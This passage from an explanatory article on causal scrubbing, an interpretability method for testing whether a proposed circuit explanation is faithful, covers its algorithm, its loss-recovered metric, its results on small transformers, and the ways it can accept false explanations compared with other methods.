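1. The reference is (5, 6, 7), so the label is True and D should answer yes.
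2. For D, the algorithm draws another input on which D should answer yes, and gets (8, 0, 4). On this input, A should answer yes and B should answer no.
3. For A, it draws an input with a first number above 3, and gets (7, 4, 2). A must therefore read 7 as its first number. The other two numbers come from a random input, which happens to be (8, 0, 4), so A runs on (7, 0, 4).
4. For B, it draws an input with a second number of 3 or less, and gets (1, 3, 8). B must read 3 as its second number. The other two come from the random input (2, 9, 1), so B runs on (2, 3, 1).
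5. C runs on another random input, (0, 2, 5).
6. D combines the three results. If the hypothesis is right, A answers yes, B answers no, and D answers yes, which matches the label.

The model received none of the three numbers in (5, 6, 7) in this run. The algorithm kept only the label and the fact that D should output yes.

Now suppose the researcher is wrong about A, and it actually checks whether the first number is above 6. The model still gets all six inputs right. The mistake could matter only on (5, 6, 7), and there B answers yes anyway. An ordinary faithfulness test would also give the circuit of A, B and D a perfect score, because leaving out C changes nothing.

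Causal scrubbing can reveal the mistake. If step 3 draws (5, 6, 7) for A instead of (7, 4, 2), A receives a 5 and outputs "no". B also outputs "no", so D gives the wrong answer. This error requires a reference labelled True (4 chances in 6), a draw of (8, 0, 4) for D (1 in 4) and a draw of (5, 6, 7) for A (1 in 3). The scrubbed model is therefore wrong in 1 run out of 18.

### Why the graph becomes a tree

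In the complete run, A received 7 as its first number, B received 2 and C received 0. This cannot happen in an ordinary run, where all three components receive the same input. Causal scrubbing therefore unfolds the graph into a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path from the input to the output. The example has nine paths from the three numbers through A, B and C, and one from the label, so the tree has ten copies of the input. Replacing a component's activation is then the same as replacing every copy of the input that leads to it. Path patching uses the same idea to rewrite a two-layer network with four copies of its input.

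The tree is especially useful when one component feeds several others. Suppose a researcher claims that an early attention head sends a name to one later head and a location to another. The tree contains two copies of the early head. One can run on any sentence with the same name as the reference sentence, and the other on any sentence with the same location. Without the tree, both later heads would receive the early head's output on a single sentence, which would have to match the reference in both name and location. That would permit fewer swaps and test the claim less thoroughly.

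### The maximum-entropy result

Redwood Research proved that the algorithm randomises the inputs as much as the hypothesis allows. Its measure of randomness is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The entropy is zero if the outcome is certain, and it is highest if every outcome is equally likely.

The theorem applies once the researcher has matched every unimportant node to a constant node in I, so that any input can replace any other there. It concerns the joint distributions over the tree's copies of the input for which, at each node of the interpretation tree, the incoming values have the same joint distribution as when all the copies are identical. Causal scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy, which is unique if the number of possible inputs is finite.

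In the example, A and B both output yes on a third of the dataset, only A on a sixth, only B on a sixth, and neither on a third. The scrubbed runs keep these proportions, so D still receives sensible combinations. But they break other links between the first and second numbers. In the dataset a 5 always comes with a 6, but in a scrubbed run A may receive a 5 while B receives a 9. If the model relied on a link like this that the researcher had not mentioned, its performance would drop.

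The total entropy equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information that each node discards. The pair of answers from A and B has an entropy of 1.92 bits, and D's answer has 0.92 bits, so D discards 1 bit. The scrubbed runs replace the discarded information with randomness. If a researcher claims that a node discards more of its input, the swaps become more varied and the explanation can fail in more ways.

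However, other permitted swaps can be more damaging than the most random ones. In the discussion of *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, contributors suggest choosing the permitted swaps that make the explanation look worst. With the mistaken claim about A, this would mean drawing (8, 0, 4) for D and (5, 6, 7) for A whenever the hypothesis allows it. The model would then be wrong on all four inputs labelled True, instead of in 1 run out of 18. One contributor notes that a worst-case score may be less informative about how wrong the hypothesis is. Finding the worst swaps also requires a search.

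### Why the cost can grow exponentially

The algorithm visits an important node once for every path from that node to the output. If an interpretation graph has two nodes at each stage, and each node feeds both nodes at the next stage, every extra stage doubles the number of paths. A graph with 10 stages has 20 nodes and 1,024 paths, while one with 20 stages has 40 nodes and more than a million paths. Conmy and colleagues consider the method impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because each path requires running part of the model.

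Unimportant parts need much less computation because the algorithm can take their activations from an ordinary run. The total computation therefore depends mainly on how detailed the explanation is. In Redwood Research's tests on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, the most detailed hypothesis required combining up to 51 inputs in a single scrubbed run. One attention head accounted for 42 of them, one for each position in the sequence.

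A detailed hypothesis also needs more data. In the example, (7, 4, 2) is the only input that starts with 7, so the algorithm can only replace that number with itself. Even a large collection of web text may contain only one passage with a particular name at three particular positions. If the dataset contains no other matching input, the claim goes untested. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by writing a program that generates matching inputs.

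Continuous quantities cause a similar problem because the method requires an exact match. If a component tracks the proportion of open parentheses, a researcher might reasonably want to swap inputs with proportions of 0.50 and 0.51, but the standard algorithm doesn't allow it. Redwood Research experimented with a version that permits approximate matches, but it left some conceptual problems unsolved.

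### Calculating loss recovered

Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_shuffled) / (L_model − L_shuffled) × 100%.

L_model is the original model's average loss and L_scrubbed is the scrubbed model's. L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the original model's outputs. If these are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the result is

(0.5 − 1.2) / (0.2 − 1.2) × 100% = 70%.

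A score of 100% means the scrubbed model performs as well as the original on average. The score can exceed 100% if the swaps help the model, or be negative if they hurt it more than shuffling the labels would.

The shuffled loss corresponds to the claim that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. It is a poor baseline in one respect, because a confident model gets a very high loss when the labels are wrong. Suppose the task in this calculation has two equally common labels. Always giving each a probability of 50% would produce a loss of about 0.69, which is 51% on this scale. A scrubbed model could therefore recover half of the loss and still predict no better than a guess that ignores the input.

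A hypothesis can also score high despite a real mistake. If the loss in the worked example is the share of wrong answers, the original model's loss is 0, shuffling the labels gives 4/9, and scrubbing with the mistaken claim about A gives 1/18. The loss recovered is 87.5%, even though the hypothesis puts A's cutoff at 3 and the true cutoff is 6. Redwood Research describes the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and says it has little meaning as a fraction. It is most useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model and dataset.

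### Choosing how to draw the random inputs

The algorithm above picks one random input for each node and uses it for all of that node's unimportant parents. Redwood Research treats this as a default. A researcher can also use the same random input for every unimportant part of the model, or a separate one for each unimportant parent of a node.

Each choice tests a slightly different claim. Suppose two unimportant heads feed the same component. Taking both replacement outputs from the same input keeps any relationship between them. Taking them from separate inputs also tests whether that relationship matters, so the hypothesis is more specific and allows more swaps. This can change the result in either direction, because breaking the relationship may harm the model or cancel out some of its errors.

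Using a separate random input for every node would make the result depend on how the researcher drew the graph. An attention layer with 12 heads would receive one random input if it were a single node, but 12 if each head were its own node. Separate inputs could also give later components combinations of activations they would never normally receive.

### Comparing average loss or individual outputs

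Loss recovered compares averages, so it can miss large changes on individual inputs. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1 and 0.5 on two inputs, and scrubbing swaps them. The average is still 0.3 and the loss recovered is 100%, although the loss on each input has changed by 0.4.

A comment on Redwood Research's appendix gives a more extreme case. A network computes sin x, but the researcher scores it on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computed cos x would have the same average squared error over a full cycle, so it would recover 100% of the loss. The reply is that the score should match what the researcher wants to explain, so if that is why the network computes sin x, the loss should measure the distance from sin x.

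The alternative is to compare the outputs on each input, for example with the KL divergence. Redwood Research prefers average loss because some of a model's behaviour may be noise. A network with random, untrained weights gives a particular output for every input, and an explanation would have to reproduce this meaningless variation to score well on a per-input comparison. In the discussion of *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one contributor adds that someone may only want to know why a model performs well, to predict whether it will perform well on new data.

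Average loss is therefore a reasonable score for an explanation of why a model performs well. Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's individual answers, including its mistakes, requires comparing individual outputs. The same scrubbed runs can be used to compute both scores, so it makes sense to report both.

### Turning a discovered circuit into a hypothesis

A circuit from a search such as ACDC is a very simple scrubbing hypothesis. Conmy and colleagues explain that each node in the circuit has a different value for every input, so the algorithm can never swap its activation for another. Everything outside the circuit takes its activation from the same corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that a hypothesis that only specifies which paths matter reduces to the standard circuit test with resampled edges. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes, however, that in full causal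 scrubbing the researcher intervenes on every connection, including those inside the circuit.

For a more detailed hypothesis, the researcher must also specify what each node computes. They must define this quantity precisely enough for a program to calculate it on every input, because the program needs to find inputs that give the same value. They also need to specify which quantities each node uses. An attention head may use different information for its query, key and value, so these usually need separate nodes.

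Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific. The researcher can begin with the circuit alone, where each node may depend on everything in the input, and then narrow the claim about one node at a time. If the loss recovered falls sharply after a change, the new claim probably leaves out something the model uses.

For example, the two hypotheses about the location signal in the name circuit use the same heads but allow different swaps. If the signal is a distance, the algorithm can use the heads' outputs from any sentence with the same distance. If it is the side of "and", the algorithm can use outputs from any sentence with the same side, even if the distance differs. Given the results of Kissane and colleagues, the second hypothesis should recover more of the performance.

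*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) shows how demanding these extra claims are, even for models trained to be easy to interpret. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, then looked for small circuits. To test whether a node's exact activation mattered, they restricted each node to two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. In a circuit that tracks nested lists, for example, one node has three meaningful values: outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. A hypothesis that treated this node as yes-or-no would permit swaps that change the answer.

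They also found in early experiments that replacing irrelevant nodes with randomly drawn activations was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. They used mean ablation for their main results and acknowledged that their circuits do not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing.

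## What causal scrubbing showed about published explanations

Redwood Research first used causal scrubbing on explanations of two small transformers, one that checks parentheses and one that predicts text. Both explanations were partly right. Later tests of the name circuit gave much lower scores than the original paper reported, while an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

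### The parenthesis checker

The first model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It has three layers with two attention heads each, and every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The model gives its answer at an extra position before the string. It classified 99.99% of the random test strings correctly.

A string is balanced if it contains equal numbers of open and closed parentheses and, reading from the right, the open ones never outnumber the closed ones. The researchers had already studied the model by hand and believed that it checks roughly these two conditions. They made three claims:

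1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an open parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks that the open ones never outnumber the closed ones.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only the position of the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 has written the overall proportion of open parentheses there, and the token's own vector shows whether it is open.
3. Head 2.1 uses every position, and each one carries the result of its check for the part of the string from there to the end.

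| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls because more specific claims permit more swaps. Under claim 1 alone, head 1.0 runs on a different string from the reference, but its input still comes from one complete string. Under claim 2, its input can combine the first parenthesis from one string, head 0.0's output from another and everything else from a third. The swaps also build up over several layers, so small errors in the explanation have more chances to affect the answer. A vague explanation can therefore outscore a more informative one, and the claim that the whole model matters would recover 100% without explaining anything.

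The score also fell only slightly when an explanation was wrong. In an earlier version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers, and this recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but the 88% alone had given no sign that a check was missing. In a control for claim 2, the researchers replaced head 0.0's output with its output on a random string and still recovered 84%, so only four points of the 88% depended on what head 0.0 contributes.

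Some of the remaining error comes from heads that do more than one job. Head 2.0 should accept strings that fail only head 2.1's check, but it rejected about half of them.

### The induction heads

The second model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, from their attention patterns. They chose a list of tokens after which repeating an earlier pattern helps much more than guessing from the current token alone. They tested the model only on web text where the current token was on this list, but did not check whether induction helped in each case.

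The model's loss on this text was 0.160. Running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213, and the researchers scored each explanation by the percentage of that 0.053 gap it closed. A score of 0% meant something different in the parenthesis experiments, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

In the simple account, an induction head forms its query from the current token, its keys from the previous-token head's output, and its values from the tokens it might copy. The researchers tested these three claims separately and together, then refined them four times.

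| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include all first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run four first-layer heads normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

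The first refinement accounts for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current or previous token. Taking their attention patterns from another text removes any information those patterns might carry about the current text. The second refinement lets the induction heads match longer sequences, such as two tokens in a row.

The third deals with three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Attention patterns from another text disrupt these heads because the copies are in different places in that text. When these heads and the previous-token head ran normally, the score rose to 91%, but the explanation became less specific.

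The last refinement restores some detail. First-layer heads read only token vectors, so a head gets the same information from any copy of a token. The researchers therefore claimed that, in forming the query, the three heads act as if they always attended to the current token. They scrubbed any difference between this prediction and the heads' actual output. This version scored 86%, and they preferred it because it describes what the heads do in more detail.

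In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The textbook description is nearly right about what the heads copy, but much less complete about what determines where they attend. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found the simple account incomplete when they tested it with path patching. Even the final hypothesis mostly identifies which information the induction heads use, but does not fully describe what they compute from it.

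Before sharing the scores, the researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original induction-heads paper to guess them, and the guesses were roughly right. But people still disagreed about what to conclude. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a published dialogue, includes a discussion of whether induction heads exist at all. One participant argued that they do not, if the term means heads that induction explains well, and guessed that code performing strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss. Another replied that heads with this behaviour recur across models and affect how the models use earlier text, and that this is far more structure than one might have expected.

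### The name circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who had helped find the name circuit, later scrubbed it. In his first test, he left the MLPs intact but allowed attention heads to pass on information only along the circuit's paths. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original faithfulness test. In a stricter test, he let information reach the start of the circuit by any route but kept only the direct connections between the heads inside it. The figure fell to 22%.

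The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But each average is over 100 sentences, which gives it a standard error of only about 6 points, so sampling noise cannot explain the drop from 87%.

Variengien suggested two reasons for the drop: resampling does more damage than the original paper's mean ablation, and causal scrubbing restricts the paths between heads as well as the heads themselves. The first reason fits the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which the circuit scored much lower under resampling. The second is less certain, because Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of heads raised the score. Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description.

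### Modular arithmetic

Nanda and Lieberum had reverse engineered a small transformer that uses trigonometry to do modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 is 3. Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, wrote his own version of the test and reported that their explanation held up "quite well", though he gave no figure.

A more recent paper, *From Groups to Rings*, applies a related test to similar networks. It examines models trained on 11 algebraic systems and proposes that each model splits its calculation into independent parts. The test measures interchange intervention accuracy, which Mueller and colleagues define as the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the explanation predicts. The accuracy was at least 0.97 for every model that had learned its system. When a model was wrong, the error tended to stay within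 one part of the calculation.

Tasks like these have exact mathematical solutions, which probably makes the models easier to explain. But an exact solution doesn't guarantee a successful explanation, since checking parentheses also has an exact solution. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* describes how two teams reached different explanations of very simple networks trained on the same kind of algebra, and how much effort it took to find out why.

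### What the percentages mean

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He now said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. But with scores this low, he thought the explanations might be good enough for making AI systems safe, or too incomplete to be useful for that.

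The parenthesis results show that the scale can be misleading. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, which counts as recovering 87%. Scrubbing with the full explanation recovered only 72%, so the scrubbed model had a higher loss than one that ignored the string. But it was more accurate, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". It seems to have kept some useful information but become far too confident when it was wrong. The researchers later said they should probably have included this comparison.

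High scores can be misleading for language models too. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10, the model 2.1 and the scrubbed model 2.6. The explanation recovers 93.7% of the gap between random guessing and the model, but a loss of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundred times smaller, so the explanation may have missed everything that makes the larger model better.

Greenblatt and colleagues debated how high the score would have to be for an advanced model. One participant estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a simple word-frequency baseline would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. It might therefore explain only abilities that pose no new danger, and the participant suggested a threshold of about 99%.

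Another participant doubted that the threshold needed to be so high. The important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may lie in a few specific places, which an explanation could cover without recovering 99% overall. Ablation may also disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with the explanation. Li and Janson found that resampling hurts performance on the name task far more than the best constant replacement does, which gives this second point some support. But their result does not show how much of the loss in a full scrubbing experiment comes from such disruption.

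### Redwood's exit and the replies

Shlegeris came to see the negative results as the main thing the method had produced, and was glad they had led Redwood to leave interpretability. He still considered loss recovered the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he believed nobody had produced a very faithful, human-understandable explanation of a non-toy model, and he did not expect anyone to. If he is right, a better way to measure faithfulness would be of little use.

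Chan agreed with much of this but said that people had continued to use the method, with reasonable success, on very small models. He mentioned his own check of modular arithmetic and two researchers who used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. He thought causal scrubbing had not spread further partly because it kept showing that explanations were incomplete.

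When causal scrubbing came out, Neel Nanda welcomed its rigour but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. That concern is reasonable if a circuit only needs to identify the main parts of a mechanism. It is less convincing as a defence of the simple induction account, which is meant to describe how the heads work but left out most of what determines their effect. Nanda previously hoped that interpretability would fully reverse engineer AI models, but in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he described it as one useful safety tool among many.

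### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail or telling apart two mechanisms that give the same answer. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing to look for good explanations, but they would judge the project by how well it did on these practical tasks. He compared this to training a language model to predict web text and then judging it by how useful it is.

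The name circuit is a good argument for testing explanations on practical tasks. It kept at most half of the logit difference under scrubbing, yet it helped Wang and colleagues find sentences that make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. Practical tasks also allow a comparison with methods that do not explain the model. If a simpler method finds more failures, a high loss recovered is a weak reason to prefer the explanation.

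However, an explanation can help with one task without being correct, and it may fail on the next. Judging explanations by task success works least well for an auditor who wants to rule out hidden mechanisms, because the auditor usually cannot know how many the explanation has missed. Researchers can plant mechanisms in test models and count how many an auditor finds, but they still have to assume that natural ones are equally easy to find. Measuring what an explanation leaves out therefore remains important for ruling out hidden mechanisms.

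### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often cite causal scrubbing but seldom run the full test. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) recommends it for checking whether a proposed structure explains a network's behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* treats it as a standard for future work to reach, and argues that using mean ablation in the meantime has relatively minor drawbacks.

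*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applied a looser version of causal scrubbing to a network that reconstructs speech from electrical recordings of one person's brain. The person spoke aloud, mouthed the words silently or only imagined saying them. The network decodes spoken words better than imagined ones, and inserting activations from spoken words improved its decoding of imagined ones.

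To find out which activations were responsible, they kept 16 of the 64 channels in an early layer, 25% of the time steps in a later one, or both. They filled the rest with activations from a different spoken example, and compared the results with those from keeping random blocks of the same size. They concluded that small parts of each layer are enough to transfer the improvement.

This tests where the useful information is, but not what the network computes from it. The replacement activations also came from spoken words, so the parts outside the selected regions could still have given later layers evidence that the words were spoken. A stricter test would fill those parts with activations from imagined speech.

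Causal scrubbing has had a wider influence through its use of resampling. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Researchers can use resampling without writing an interpretation graph. This is much less work, but it leaves their claims about what each component computes untested.

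## When causal scrubbing accepts a false explanation

An explanation passes causal scrubbing if the swaps it permits leave the average loss unchanged. Wrong explanations can also pass, which is hard to notice in a trained model because nobody knows the right explanation. In 2023, researchers therefore tried the method on small computational graphs they had written themselves.

### A test with known answers

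One graph adds four digits from left to right, so [4, 9, 6, 1] gives ((4 + 9) + 6) + 1 = 20. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph might add the digits. They scrubbed each one with 10,000 samples and measured the average squared error.

The correct order had a loss of 0, while shuffling the labels gave 68.2. Exchanging the first two digits also gave a loss of about 0, as it should, because the first step produces the same number either way. Other exchanges raised the loss, and hypotheses that got more steps wrong had higher losses.

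Suppose we hypothesize that the first step adds the last two digits, when it actually adds the first two. Causal scrubbing can then replace the step's output with its output on [0, 2, 3, 4], since 3 + 4 equals 6 + 1. The step's output falls from 13 to 2, so the total falls from 20 to 9.

### Gains that cancel losses

Another of their graphs adds a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is 1 or −1, with equal probability. A researcher who claims that the graph ignores this number can replace it with the last number from a random input:

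| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same number | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The graph uses the last number every time, but the average error is still 2, so the loss recovered is 100%. This could not happen if the graph always gave the right total, because any change to the total would then increase the error. Cancellation is therefore a bigger risk when a model performs poorly.

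A false hypothesis can even score better than the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that is asked for a bit it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. If easy and hard rounds are equally common, the model averages 0.25 points.

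Now suppose a researcher claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. The swaps can then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct in the hard round. Half of the hard rounds now score 10, and the average rises to 2.625. This improvement comes from the choice of swaps, and the model still cannot work out the correct answers in hard rounds.

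### Claims that are too general

A third graph takes two whole numbers, x and y, from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x < 1/y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x > y has a scrubbed loss of 0, because the two checks always agree on these numbers.

This hypothesis is not strictly false, because a single node in an interpretation graph specifies only the result for each input, not how the model computes it. Similarly, "this part sorts the list" is true whichever sorting algorithm the part uses. To claim that a model uses a particular algorithm, the researcher has to give each step of the algorithm its own node. Causal scrubbing can then reject the claim if the model sorts the list another way.

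The distinction matters most on new inputs. If x is −1 and y is 2, then 1/x is less than 1/y but x is not greater than y. A perfect score on the numbers from 1 to 9 doesn't show which answer the graph will give for these values.

### Properties that occur together

Suppose a component detects question marks, but a researcher thinks it detects sentences that start with a question word such as "what". If every sentence in the dataset has both properties or neither, the two claims allow the same swaps and get the same score. Redwood Research warns that strongly correlated properties also cause problems. If half of the sentences have each property and the two agree in 98% of sentences, only about 4% of the swaps allowed by the mistaken claim change whether the component detects a question mark.

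The remedy is to add inputs that separate the properties, such as "What a day." Kissane and colleagues did this for the location signal in the name circuit.

Breaking a correlation inside the model can also misleadingly improve the score. In the earlier example of a neuron that squares the sum of two signals, the term 2x₁x₂ was interference. A researcher could split this term into two copies of x₁x₂ and draw each copy from a different random input. The two errors would then partly cancel, halving the variance of the noise. Redwood Research points out that this reduction in noise can make up for something useful that the explanation has left out.

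### Missing components that work against the answer

The negative heads in the name circuit lower the correct name's logit, so an explanation that omits them can look better than it should. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit difference, an undiscovered head adds 1 and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 4. If the explanation includes only the name movers, causal scrubbing runs the other two heads on unrelated sentences, so they contribute nothing on average. The total is still 4, and the explanation appears complete.

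### Too few inputs to swap

A false claim can also pass because the dataset has no matching inputs. For example, a researcher might claim that a component computes the ratio of two measurements when it actually computes their difference. If no two inputs have the same ratio, the component's activation can be swapped only with itself, so the swap changes nothing and the test can't detect the error. Rounding the ratios would create matches, but it would test a less precise claim. At a minimum, researchers should report how often a swap used a different input.

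### Comparing individual inputs

Comparing the loss on each input before and after scrubbing would expose the mistake about the last number, because the error changes by 2 in half of the runs.

Averages can hide such mismatches in language models too, as they did when the hand-found name circuit failed to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap even when mistakes were common. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuit wrong. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

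Comparing individual outputs does not reveal every omission. A commenter on Redwood Research's appendix gives the example of a model that computes

sin x + sin x − sin x.

An explanation that mentions only one of the three terms predicts every output correctly. By default, causal scrubbing runs the other two terms on the same random input, so they cancel exactly. Drawing a separate input for each term would usually expose the omission.

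### Looking for the worst cases

Choosing the most damaging permitted swaps would also expose the mistake about the last number. These swaps turn every −1 into 1 and leave every 1 alone, which raises the average error from 2 to 3 and lowers the loss recovered to 75%.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests how three published circuits behave in the worst cases. For each circuit, it pairs every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, and measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's for all one million pairs.

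| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than task | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python task | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name task | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the sentences on which the name circuit did worst involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. The greater-than circuit was more reliable, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The test was harsher than the original tests because the corrupted sentences could also change details such as the object and the place.

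The highest value in a sample is not an upper limit, but a researcher can set a probable limit on a percentile. Suppose they draw n independent samples and use the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ as a cautious estimate of the p-th percentile, where ε is a small safety margin. The probability that this estimate is high enough is

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 99th percentile, 95% confidence takes 1,049 samples with a margin of 0.005. For the 99.9th percentile, 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples with a margin of 0.0005. Even then, the limit does not cover the worst one in a thousand inputs, which may be the ones that a safety auditor cares about most.

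### Letting an adversary add details

Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation. The adversary writes a second hypothesis, and the test makes only the swaps that both hypotheses allow. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

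In the guessing game, the adversary can add that the model distinguishes easy rounds from hard ones. Hard rounds can then no longer use guesses from easy rounds, and the average score falls from 2.625 to 0.25. In the name mover example, pointing out the negative head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, revealing that the explanation omits another head that helps.

An adversary who restricts the swaps would not expose the mistake about the last number. Under any restriction, 1 replaces −1 as often as −1 replaces 1, so the errors still cancel. Exposing this mistake requires comparing individual inputs or searching for the worst swap.

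In this proposal, the adversary may need to redraw the model's graph in a way that conflicts with the original hypothesis, and nobody knows how to combine the two in general. The resulting explanations may also be too complicated for people to understand. Redwood Research suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation, so even an explanation that an adversary has failed to refute should remain open to revision.

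### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions, unlike causal scrubbing, include swaps that should change the answer. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates them with a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results.

1. Run the network on a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is false.
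2. Run it on a square, a pentagon, a triangle and a triangle, where the first pair does not match.
3. In the algorithm, replace the first pair's result from step 1 with its result from step 2. Now neither pair matches, so the predicted answer is true.
4. In the network, make the same replacement in the four neurons that are supposed to hold this result, and check whether the answer becomes true.

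The 81 possible inputs give 531,441 ways to choose the original input and a separate replacement for each pair's result. The network gives the predicted answer every time, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, as expected, because the researchers chose its weights to carry out the algorithm.

An accuracy below 100% does not show which inputs an explanation fails on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs within which every swap gives the predicted result. An explanation may be exact for one such group even if its average accuracy over all inputs is mediocre.

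False explanations can also pass this test. A quantity may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. On the name task, their maps reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but assumes that the model stores information linearly.

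### Locally consistent abstractions

Both of these methods compare only the final outputs. A locally consistent abstraction also checks the steps in between. It uses a translation, τ, from the model's activations to the values in the explanation. For each node, the test checks whether

f(τ(a)) = τ(g(a)).

Here a is the activations that feed into the node, g is the function the model applies to them, and f is the corresponding function in the explanation. Translating a and then applying f should give the same result as applying g to a and then translating the output.

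Researchers usually have to train the translation, so they may reject a correct explanation because training failed to find one. A translation that is too flexible could also compute the claimed values itself instead of reading them from the model.

The step-by-step test takes time proportional to the size of the graphs, whereas causal scrubbing can take exponential time. It also stops small errors from building up. Suppose a model simulates a double pendulum and the explanation describes the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost right, but after enough steps the model and the explanation predict completely different positions. The step-by-step test finds only a small error, while comparing the final outputs makes the explanation look completely wrong.

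### Explanations on which the methods disagree

Each method accepts some explanations that another rejects.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component carries the whole input | Accepts | Reject | Rejects |
| The model has an extra step that never affects the output | Accepts | Accept | Rejects |
| Only one of two identical mechanisms exists | Rejects | Reject | Accepts |
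| Identical components have different jobs | Rejects | Accept if they swap one component at a time | Rejects |

Causal scrubbing accepts a false explanation in which every component carries the whole input. Suppose a model adds two numbers, and component A carries only the first. According to the false explanation, A carries both, and the last step reads the total from A. Causal scrubbing can then swap A's activation only between identical inputs, so the output doesn't change. An interchange intervention can reveal the error by running the model on (1, 2) and inserting A's activation from (5, 6). If the explanation were true, the output would be 11, but it is 5 + 2 = 7. The explanation also fails local consistency, because no translation can recover the second number from the first.

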